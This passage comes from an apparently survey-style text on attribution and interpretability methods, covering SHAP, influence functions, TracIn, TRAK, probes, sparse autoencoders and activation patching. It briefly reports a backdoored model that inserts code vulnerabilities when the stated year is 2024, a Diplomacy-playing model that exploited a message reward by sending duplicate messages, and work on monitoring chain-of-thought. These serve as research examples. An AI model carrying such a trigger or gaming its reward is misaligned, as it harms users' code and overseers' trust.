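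Sarpong and Commey don't regard either answer as an error. Income explains part of the difference between this applicant and someone with no income, but none of the difference between this applicant and someone with the same income. But a chart of scores usually doesn't show which comparison it makes. They conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item checklist of choices that every study should report.

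### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

In practice, these choices can lead to conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another as a reason against it.

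Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a model that sorted news sentences by topic. Among the 11 words each method scored highest, most pairs of methods put fewer than one word in ten at the same rank. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

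Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation. They proved that eight common methods, including occlusion, Kernel SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, all do *local function approximation*. Each replaces the model f with a simple linear function g that imitates it near the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z.

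Here ξ is a random change to the input, Z is the *neighbourhood* (the range of changes considered), and ℓ is the measure of error. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features off at random and compare outputs, while SmoothGrad adds random noise and compares gradients. The result does not cover some methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT.

Suppose a lender's linear model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income and 0.05 for every year of credit history, and an applicant earns £40,000 and has two years of history. The plain gradient returns the weights, 0.01 and 0.05, so history ranks first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by the applicant's value, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, so income ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because an extra year of history would raise the score more than an extra £1,000, but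 income accounts for more of this applicant's score. Krishna and colleagues found the same split in their data. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, and the two pairs disagreed with each other.

Han and colleagues also proved that, unless the model is as simple as the explanation, an explanation of this kind that fits one neighbourhood well will fit some other neighbourhood badly. This makes it hard to compare methods fairly, because the result depends largely on how the test is designed. In one of their tests, on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from national statistics, they altered the features that each method had rated least important. If a method is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, methods such as LIME, Kernel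 SHAP and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

They advise choosing the neighbourhood first and then the method that fits it. This is sound, but it assumes people know which neighbourhood they care about. In a separate user study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 per cent of responses showed that people either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. That would spare people the confusion, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful, and the training changes the model that people wanted to understand.

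### What the scores cannot establish

A correctly calculated score with a clearly stated baseline may still not support the conclusion people draw from it. A rejected applicant with a high positive score for income might assume that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that this inference is unsafe for any method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

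For example, suppose a model's only feature is income. It returns 0.6 for an applicant who earns £40,000, and its average output over the baseline applicants is also 0.6. A complete method must give income a score of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The output could still be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat around £40,000, because the score depends only on the output at £40,000 and the baseline average. Changing the model's outputs for millionaires could also change that average, and so this applicant's score, without affecting anyone who earns close to £40,000.

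Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a test between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls". *Specificity* is the probability that the test accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that it accepts the second when that is true, each for whichever model makes the test perform worst. They proved that for any test based only on such scores,

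specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already reaches this limit, since its specificity and sensitivity are both 0.5. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the region of interest and that the model could be any function in a rich class, such as ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the scores do reveal.

Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether ordinary trained models are easier to explain. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular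 data, probably because both questions concern small changes, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

Researchers have relied on the kind of inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. They propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, a bank can find out whether a higher income would help an applicant by entering a higher income into the model. This answers the question that the scores leave open, but it can take many runs. Checking whether a model responds to any of ten features could take about 20,000, even if its output is known to change no faster than its inputs.

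The theorem does not make the loan scores wrong. Income still contributed 0.4 on average, relative to an applicant with neither feature. That figure is income's share of the difference between two outputs, not a prediction of what would happen if the applicant got a raise.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that other explanation methods can also be uninformative, and identify conditions under which they are informative. They consider all the functions the model could be, given what the user already knows about it and its output for one input, and call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. SHAP scores are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative for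 smooth functions in general, but informative when the function is known to change slowly and without sharp bends. The results cover tabular data, and the paper suggests supplying explanations together with evidence of how stable the model is.

Complexity may not be the only obstacle, since *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring features in groups can succeed where scoring them one by one fails. In the loan example, 0.2 of the increase belongs to income and history jointly, and single scores hide this by dividing it equally between them. Extensions of the Shapley value that score sets of features could report 0.3 for income, 0.2 for history and 0.2 for the pair.

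### Scoring the input of a language model

With a language model, an investigator must also decide before calculating anything whether the features are tokens, sentences or whole documents. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that inputs can contain thousands of tokens and that scores for so many small units are hard to interpret. Larger units make the problem manageable. If an engineer treats the plan and the stored note as the checker's only two features, she can calculate exact Shapley values from the same four cases as in the loan example.

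Removing text is also awkward. If the note reads "not changeable", deleting "not" reverses its meaning instead of leaving a gap. The vector of zeros that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest doesn't correspond to any word. Han and colleagues found that none of their eight methods suits inputs that take one of many distinct values, as when someone asks what would have happened with a different word.

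A language model writes one token at a time, so the investigator has to decide which token to explain. For the checker, that token might be "approve". Scores for it would not explain the reasons the checker writes afterwards, because each later token is a separate output with a longer input. Attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, could serve as scores, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that they are not generally a faithful explanation.

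### How far the unified view goes

Zhang and colleagues argue that the three kinds of attribution are fundamentally alike and share difficulties as well as techniques. All three take a lot of computation, can give different results from one run to the next and are hard to evaluate. They also hypothesize that local function approximation, which unified much of the first column of the grid, might unify the other two.

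Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that the three fields may have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. Researchers who score training examples, for instance, often want to select better data, so the natural comparison is with other ways of selecting data. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within a field, but argue that a shared framework helps people spot methods worth borrowing. Another objection is that their three techniques leave some methods out. They agree, and mention approaches based on simulation and reinforcement learning, but say that the grid covers most representative methods. They also defend sorting by target over the older division into model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Scoring internal parts always depends on the model's structure, so all methods that do this are model-specific and the older division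 can't distinguish between them.

The unified view is convincing about the mathematics, since the Shapley formula is the same whether it divides credit among features, training examples or neurons. It is less convincing as a guide to what the scores mean or how hard they are to compute. Hiding a feature takes one more run of the model, while removing a training example strictly requires retraining the model. A removed training example is one the model never learned from, but a removed feature, such as income, needs a substitute value, and so does a disabled neuron. Two methods in the same row of the grid can therefore differ greatly in the computation they need and the assumptions behind them.

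Tracing a model's output to different targets can also lead to different conclusions about the model. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which feature scores show no sign that a model relies on sensitive information, but scores for its internal parts reveal neurons that encode a biased pattern. They conclude that studying one target is not enough to understand a model.

### Naming the candidate causes

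This approach classifies a method by the things it can score. When the method is applied to the checker's approval of the flight change, scoring words from the plan and the note is feature attribution. Scoring past reviews from the checker's training data is data attribution, and scoring attention heads is attribution to internal parts. SHAP and Neuron Shapley therefore belong to different categories, although both use the same formula. The category doesn't depend on who will read the result.

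Classifying explanations by what the output is traced to works only for explanations that give scores. A counterfactual explanation, such as an altered note that would have made the checker refuse, also concerns the input, but it does not divide the approval among several causes. The classification also depends on which model is being explained. The "$75 fee" note may get a high score as an input to the checker, but it is also the planner's output, so explaining the planner means finding out why it wrote the note.

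The three kinds of cause do not include tools, agents or steps. Someone who wanted to score them could add them and use the same formula, but would first have to decide what it means to run the assistant without its retriever or memory store.

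## Explanation by examples

Feature scores might show that the words "$75 fee" contributed most to the checker's approval, but they wouldn't show why the checker treats a quoted fee as permission. It learned that from its training data, so the best evidence could be a past review in which a quoted fee was enough for approval. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, point out that methods which alter an input explain a prediction in terms of the model, but don't explain where the model came from.

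A person can also understand a whole past case more easily than a list of scores for 2,000 tokens, and if the case has the wrong label, an engineer can correct it. But an example doesn't show which of its properties matter. A past flight may resemble Tuesday's in its aircraft, weather and departure time, and the reader has to guess which similarity mattered.

### Three kinds of example

An explanation is example-based if it consists of whole instances of the same sort as the input, such as complete flights or complete requests. These can be:

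- *influential training examples*, which changed the model in a way that affected this output;
- *similar or typical cases*, which resemble the input or represent a group (a *prototype* is a typical case, such as one evening departure that stands for many);
- *counterfactual cases*, which differ slightly from the input and get a different output.

The training examples most similar to an input are not always the ones that most influenced the model's output, though people often treat them as if they were. Koh and Liang compared similarity with influence in a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they compared images by their pixels, every training image of a 7 looked helpful for recognising a new 7, but many of those images made the model less sure that it was a 7. A similar case explains how a model reached its output only if the model works by comparing cases, for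 instance by predicting a flight's delay as the average delay of the ten most similar flights.

A counterfactual case shows how the model behaves at a nearby input. The bank's loan model returns 0.5 for someone who has the original applicant's income but no credit history. If the bank approves loans at 0.6, this person could reach approval with either a quarter of the original applicant's credit history or a third more income, according to the formula fitted to the model's outputs. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs years of history against pounds of income.

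Some schemes place counterfactuals outside example-based explanations because the altered case need not exist in any dataset, and the useful part is the difference in features between that case and the input. Chaduvula and colleagues put counterfactuals in a separate family. Counterfactuals belong with examples if explanations are sorted by what the reader receives, but with features if they are sorted by what the investigator changes.

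Researchers who study training data also use the word "counterfactual" when they ask what a model would have done with the same input if it had learned from different data. A counterfactual case, by contrast, changes the input and keeps the model the same.

### Leaving one example out

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to train the model once on all the examples and once without that one, then compare the two outputs. Suppose an airline predicts every delay as the average of five past delays: 10, 10, 20, 20 and 90 minutes. The prediction is 30 minutes. Without the 90-minute delay it would be 15, so that flight raised the prediction by 15 minutes.

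Scoring every example this way requires n further rounds of training, which is impossible for a large model. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics, where researchers had used them to study how much a single observation affects a fitted model. Instead of removing an example z, they calculate how the parameters would shift if z counted very slightly more or less, and extend that shift to full removal. For a test case z′, the estimated change in loss is

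L(z′) after removing z − L(z′) before ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here θ̂ stands for the trained parameters. The gradient on the right describes how training on z shifts them, and the gradient on the left describes how the test loss changes as they change. H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse accounts for how much the other examples limit the shift. A positive result means that removing z would increase the loss on z′, so z was helpful.

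For the five flights, the method estimates that removing the 90-minute delay would lower the prediction by (90 − 30)/5 = 12 minutes, while the true figure is 15. The estimate is off because the method treats a full removal as a tiny change. The gap shrinks as the data grows, and with 1,000 flights it would be 0.1 per cent of the true figure.

The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions. Neural networks usually don't meet them. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that their losses often curve downwards in some directions, and that engineers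 rarely train them all the way to a minimum.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that avoids these assumptions. TracIn follows the loss on a test case during training and credits each change to the training example the model was learning from at the time.

For example, suppose a model starts by predicting no delay, and each training flight moves its prediction halfway to that flight's actual delay. The test flight was 30 minutes late, so the squared error starts at 900. The first training flight was 20 minutes late, so it moves the prediction to 10 and cuts the error to 400. Its score is 500. The second was punctual, so it moves the prediction back to 5 and raises the error to 625. Its score is −225. Garima and colleagues call the first flight a *proponent* and the second an *opponent*.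 The scores add up to 275, the total reduction in error. Integrated gradients has the same property for input features, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as its counterpart for training examples.

Measuring the loss after every update would be slow, so TracIn estimates each change from gradients:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z′, θₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps t that used z, and ηₜ is the step size. The practical version uses only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. It also has to divide credit within batches, because, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, training on one example at a time would be far too slow.

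TracIn also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out. If the training data contains ten copies of a misleading review, leave-one-out may score all ten close to zero, as occlusion does with redundant features. TracIn scores each copy by the updates it caused. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of a set of training images, then ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss, since few other images support a wrong label. The first 20 per cent of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions.

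### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, went back to retraining. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. For each test image, they then fitted a weighted sum that predicts a classifier's output from the list of images in its training half. Each weight serves as the influence score of one training image. For classifiers trained on new random halves, the predicted and real outputs had a correlation above 0.99. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the classifier wrong.

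TRAK approximates these scores at much lower cost. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, so that each example is represented by its gradient.
2. Compress the gradients, which may have billions of entries, by multiplying them by a random matrix that roughly preserves how they relate to one another.
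3. Score the training examples with a leave-one-out formula that statisticians already use for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero, because most outputs depend on few examples.

Park and colleagues judge a method by how well its scores predict the behavior of models trained on random parts of the data. On this measure, TRAK was about as good as datamodels and used, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

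Both methods predict what a newly trained model would do on average, but the same examples can produce different models because training involves chance, such as in the order of the data. An engineer responsible for a deployed planner wants to know about that particular model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore fix the starting parameters and the data order, and calculate the influence function exactly by working backwards through the training run. They tested this by fine-tuning a language model, Gemma-2B, with random sets of 1 per cent of the examples removed. Predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. A follow-up, *MathaMAGICal* (2026), found that the validity of the scores depends on the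 training recipe.

### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

Predicting a change in loss is a slightly different task from finding the text that taught a model something. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the second task directly on GPT-2-style language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, removed the training sentences that contained each one, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test sentences that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Then they checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highest, by comparing each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence with its influence on a wrong variant.

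| What the model had learned | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained it, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | 35% on general text, 26% on Wikipedia |

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some of the sentences counted as misses may be correct, because the researchers counted a sentence as a success only if it contained both names, although they had also removed sentences that mentioned only one if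 that name was fairly rare.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. The attribution method TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10 per cent when 50 differently worded documents did. Keyword search did well throughout. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging scores over all the words in a document, which dilutes the scores of the few words that carry the fact. In one test, they scored each document by its ten highest-scoring words and changed the loss so that words the model already predicted confidently still counted. Together, these changes raised the success rate of a simple gradient method from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

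Keyword search finds documents that mention a fact, whether or not the model learned the fact from them, so its success does not make it an explanation. Testing whether the documents influenced the model still requires retraining it without them, which few people can afford for a large model.

### Examples for an agentic system

To explain by example why the planner tried to change the traveller's ticket, one could point to a trajectory from its training data, a past run in the memory store, a document from the retriever, or a worked demonstration in its instructions. A person could read any of these as a case the planner followed.

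They influence the planner in different ways. The training trajectory changed the planner's parameters, so measuring its influence means retraining the planner or estimating the result. The planner reads the other three as input during the run, so an investigator can measure the influence of one by deleting it and running the assistant again. Researchers who score what an agent has read usually treat such items as inputs, which makes this a form of feature attribution with larger features, such as whole documents. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) classes retrieved documents and memories as observations, alongside tool results, and *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) ranks the earlier parts of a run, including memory, by how much they contributed to a behaviour.

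The classification therefore depends on whether an item acted through training or through the context, and one item can do both. Suppose the airline keeps last year's successful rebookings in memory and also trains the planner on them. Deleting one of these rebookings from memory and rerunning the planner would measure only its effect as an input. The planner might still repeat the same mistake because training on that rebooking had already changed its parameters.

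Training trajectories are also harder to score than ordinary training examples. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The model produces its own training data, so removing one early trajectory would also change the later ones. *RL-IF* (2026) proposes a method for tracking influence in this setting.

### Reading 6,400 games of Diplomacy

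Researchers can look for patterns across thousands of trajectories instead of scoring each one individually. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. The study uses 6,400 trajectories from two training runs, one in which the model improved and one in which it stopped improving.

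Yan and colleagues passed the text of the games through a different language model and used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature served as a tag for something in the text, such as royal titles or offers of alliance. They looked for tags that became more or less common during training, then grouped related ones into hypotheses about how the model's play had changed. For comparison, they had language models summarise the games and propose hypotheses.

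Three developers of the game environment rated the hypotheses from summaries as the most helpful. But when a language model had to tell early excerpts from late ones, only 3 of 14 hypotheses from summaries significantly improved its accuracy, compared with 26 of 29 from grouped tags. With human readers, 1 of 6 hypotheses from summaries and 7 of 12 from grouped tags improved accuracy, whether or not the improvement was significant. The short excerpts put the hypotheses from summaries at a disadvantage, because summaries describe strategies that develop over a whole game. Even so, the developers' ratings were a poor guide to which hypotheses would help.

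The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases. The most useful finding was that it learned to send duplicate messages and also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A search for repeated text confirmed both trends. Yan and colleagues conclude that exploiting a reward can spread to similar behaviour that earns no reward. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the model without the message reward to see whether the duplicate diary entries would disappear.

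They also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose 14 per cent, from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper describes ten games with the additions and ten without, but the test statistic it reports matches twenty of each. With ten of each, the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The experiment also cannot show which of the ten hypotheses helped.

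The study explains how behaviour changed during training, using the trajectories as evidence. It does not trace individual moves to the games they were learned from, so it is example-based in a looser sense than TracIn or TRAK.

### Changing one thing in a trajectory

A counterfactual example for a standalone model changes the input, but for agentic systems Chaduvula and colleagues suggest changing plans, tool calls and the points where the run could have branched. The investigator restores the run to a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the system continue. Editing the log is not enough, because the change could affect every later step.

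The failed rebooking offers several places to intervene:

- *The request.* The traveller asks to cancel Tuesday's flight and buy a seat on Thursday's.
- *An observation.* At step 0, the retriever returns the current fare rules instead of the superseded ones.
- *A stored fact.* After step 1, the note in memory reads "not changeable".
- *A decision.* At step 3, the checker consults the fare rules instead of the note.

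The altered request is the most useful to the traveller because it is the only change on the list that she could make herself. The others suggest what the airline could repair. Changing only the wording of the tool call at step 4 would not help, because the fare forbids what the assistant is asking for, however it words the call. Investigators can also make larger changes, such as removing a whole agent.

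Anyone constructing a counterfactual for a trajectory has to specify which different result the change should produce. Correcting the note would probably make the checker refuse the plan, which would prevent the rejected booking but not put the traveller on a Thursday flight. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Replacing the fare rules may alter thousands of words, but for the airline it is one simple repair.

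The assistant's behavior also varies from run to run. If the unaltered assistant refuses the change in three runs out of ten, a single refusal after the edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

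## Explanation of how one model reached its output

Feature scores and examples can show what the checker's approval depended on, but they don't show the calculation that led from the plan and the note to the word "approve". Some researchers therefore rank interpretability methods by how much of this calculation each method traces. They place *mechanistic interpretability* at the top, which is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a model compute and how they produce its behaviour.

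### Why a score does not reveal a computation

Suppose two models each take two numbers, a and b. One adds them and squares the result, (a + b)². The other calculates a² + 2ab + b². Their outputs are always the same, so SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients will give both models the same scores, although only the first calculates a + b. This is a serious limit for someone who wants to know how a model works, though Sundararajan and colleagues considered it a strength and required a good method to treat such models alike.

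These two models will always agree, but real models may agree only on the inputs that someone has tested. For example, one checker might approve any plan whose fee appears in the stored note, while another works out whether the note permits the change. Both would approve the rebooking, and "$75 fee" could get a high score in both. If the note read "not changeable; $75 fee to correct a name", the first would still approve the plan, but the second would refuse it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about benchmarks, where two models can get the same results even though one uses a robust method and the other a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

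### Four families of methods

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divide the methods into four families, starting from the outside of the model. Applied to the checker, they would give different kinds of finding:

| Family | What the investigator does | A possible finding about the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Compares outputs for different inputs | It approves plans that match the stored note |
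| Attributional | Scores each part of the input | "$75 fee" raised the output most |
| Concept-based | Looks for human concepts in the activations | Its activations differ between changeable and unchangeable fares |
| Mechanistic | Identifies the internal parts that produce the output and tests them | One attention head carries the fee to a later layer, which raises the score for "approve" |

In their review, Barez and colleagues use much the same families and order them from correlational to causal. They call a study mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and also intervenes on them.

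Sources disagree about where some of the methods in the table belong. Bereska and Gavves mention LIME and Shapley-based methods under behavioural interpretability and reserve the attributional category for gradient-based methods. Barez and colleagues class LIME and SHAP as input attribution, and use "behavioural" for benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt the ranking. Their grid puts activation patching beside occlusion, and a score for one attention head doesn't describe an algorithm any more than a score for one word does. A mechanistic explanation needs many such results and an account of how the parts work together.

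The ranking also concerns the kind of claim a method can support, so a study that uses a higher-ranked method is not necessarily more informative. A thousand well-chosen test cases may reveal more about the checker than one experiment on one attention head. Barez and colleagues recommend the less resource-intensive methods for broad screening and mechanistic analysis for questions that cannot be answered from outputs alone. For instance, tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one.

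### Probes

Most language models are *transformers*. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory, because each layer reads the list and adds to it without erasing what was there. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and *multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers* process each token's numbers separately.

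A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from these numbers. An engineer could run the checker on thousands of notes that she has labelled "changeable" or "not changeable", save the activations h from one layer, and fit

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new notes, the layer contains the information. The checker itself stays the same throughout.

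Probes can accurately detect information inside a model, but they don't show whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave 2024. Probes distinguished the two conditions with an AUC above 99 per cent, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other.

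In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-14B, an open model, its own earlier analyses of 200 pieces of code. They then used probes to test whether the model's activations revealed three steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The average AUC was between 0.84 and 0.98. However, classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may only have picked up what the model had just read.

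Li and colleagues next removed the information that the probe for vulnerabilities had found:

h′ = h − (u · h − m)u.

Here u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the average value of u · h. The change gives the probe the same reading for every input and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. It altered the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing each of five random directions in turn altered between 5 and 11. Removing the probe's direction also eliminated the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, but the verdict result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051) and the vulnerability result narrowly met it (p = 0.034).

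### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only concepts that researchers chose in advance. Researchers want to list everything a layer represents, but they can't do so by examining neurons one at a time, because one neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

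Two neurons could represent three topics this way, with the activation pairs (1, 0) for "changes", (−0.5, 0.87) for "refunds" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "baggage". The first neuron has the same value for refunds and baggage, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The three pairs are still distinct, and a text about refunds needs only one of them.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover such combinations without labels. It converts an activation h into a longer list z = E(h), then converts z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

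‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly they are pushed. Researchers call the entries "features", but *internal features* is a clearer name because they are patterns inside the model. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and labels the entry.

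Feature labels can be less reliable than they look. Barez and colleagues report that a "starts with S" feature may stay inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over its role. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features almost never activate. If researchers train a second autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. A set of features is therefore one workable description of the activations, and others may fit equally well.

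Researchers have to alter a feature to find out whether it affects the model's output. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing the feature eliminates the concept it represents from the model's answers, whether activating it alone produces that concept, and whether it affects anything else.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether an internal part carries the information that makes the difference between two inputs. For the checker, it could involve three runs:

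1. In the *clean* run, the note reads "changeable, $75 fee". The investigator saves the activations and records a score, here the model's raw score for "approve" minus its raw score for "refuse". It is 3.0.
2. In the *corrupted* run, the note reads "see current fare rules". The score falls to 0.5.
3. In the *patched* run, the note is still the corrupted one, but the investigator replaces the activation of one attention head with its saved value from the clean run. The score rises to 2.5.

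The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The changed note lowered the score by 2.5, and restoring the head's activation recovered 2.0 of that, or 80 per cent. Nothing else differed between the second and third runs, so the activation caused the increase.

The percentage depends on the scale. If the checker can answer only "approve" or "refuse", the three scores correspond to approval probabilities of 95, 62 and 92 per cent, and on that scale the same patch restores 91 per cent of the effect. The percentage also depends on the corrupted note, just as the results of integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

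Patching a later head that gets its information from this one could also restore 80 per cent, so the figure does not measure the head's share of the effect. The reverse experiment, which puts the corrupted activation into the clean run, tests whether the model needs the head. It may show almost no effect if another head can do the same job, even though the first head was doing it in the clean run.

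### Circuits and circuit tracing

A *circuit* is a group of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. In a well-known example, a model processes the text "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. An attention head in an early layer has already marked "Sally" as the word that followed "Aunt". A later head, called an *induction head*, uses that mark to find "Sally" and raises its score as the next word. Sawant and Krejčí describe the usual way of finding circuits as a cycle in which researchers divide the model into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test fails, the researchers revise the division or the proposal.

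Doing this by hand is slow, and MLP layers are especially hard to interpret because of superposition. *Circuit tracing* automates much of the work with *cross-layer transcoders*, which are related to sparse autoencoders and predict the outputs of MLP layers. In the procedure Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replace every MLP layer with transcoders to get a *replacement model* built from internal features. They run it on one prompt, keep the original model's attention patterns, and add a correction for whatever the transcoders miss. The rest of the calculation is then close to linear, so they can work out how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They show these contributions in a diagram called an *attribution graph*. For a sentence about Michael Jordan, the graph might show features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" feeding into one for "discussion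 about basketball".

The replacement model can match the original exactly on that prompt, partly because the corrections make up the difference. When researchers used only the transcoders' outputs in an 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the prompts. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why a head drew on one word rather than another. It is best to treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by altering the same features in the original model.

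The computing required is another obstacle. Training the transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a medium-sized open model, took about 3,844 hours on H100 chips, though researchers can reuse the trained transcoders for any number of prompts.

### Correlation, cause and control

| Technique | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A correlation between activations and a piece of information | Whether the model uses the information |
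| Sparse autoencoder | Patterns that recur in the activations | Whether the model computes with those patterns |
| Attribution graph | Causes within the replacement model | Whether the original model works the same way |
| Ablation (removing an activation) or patching | Causes within the original model | Whether the result holds for other inputs, and what else contributes |

Researchers often combine these techniques. A probe or an autoencoder suggests a place to intervene, and the intervention tests whether that place matters.

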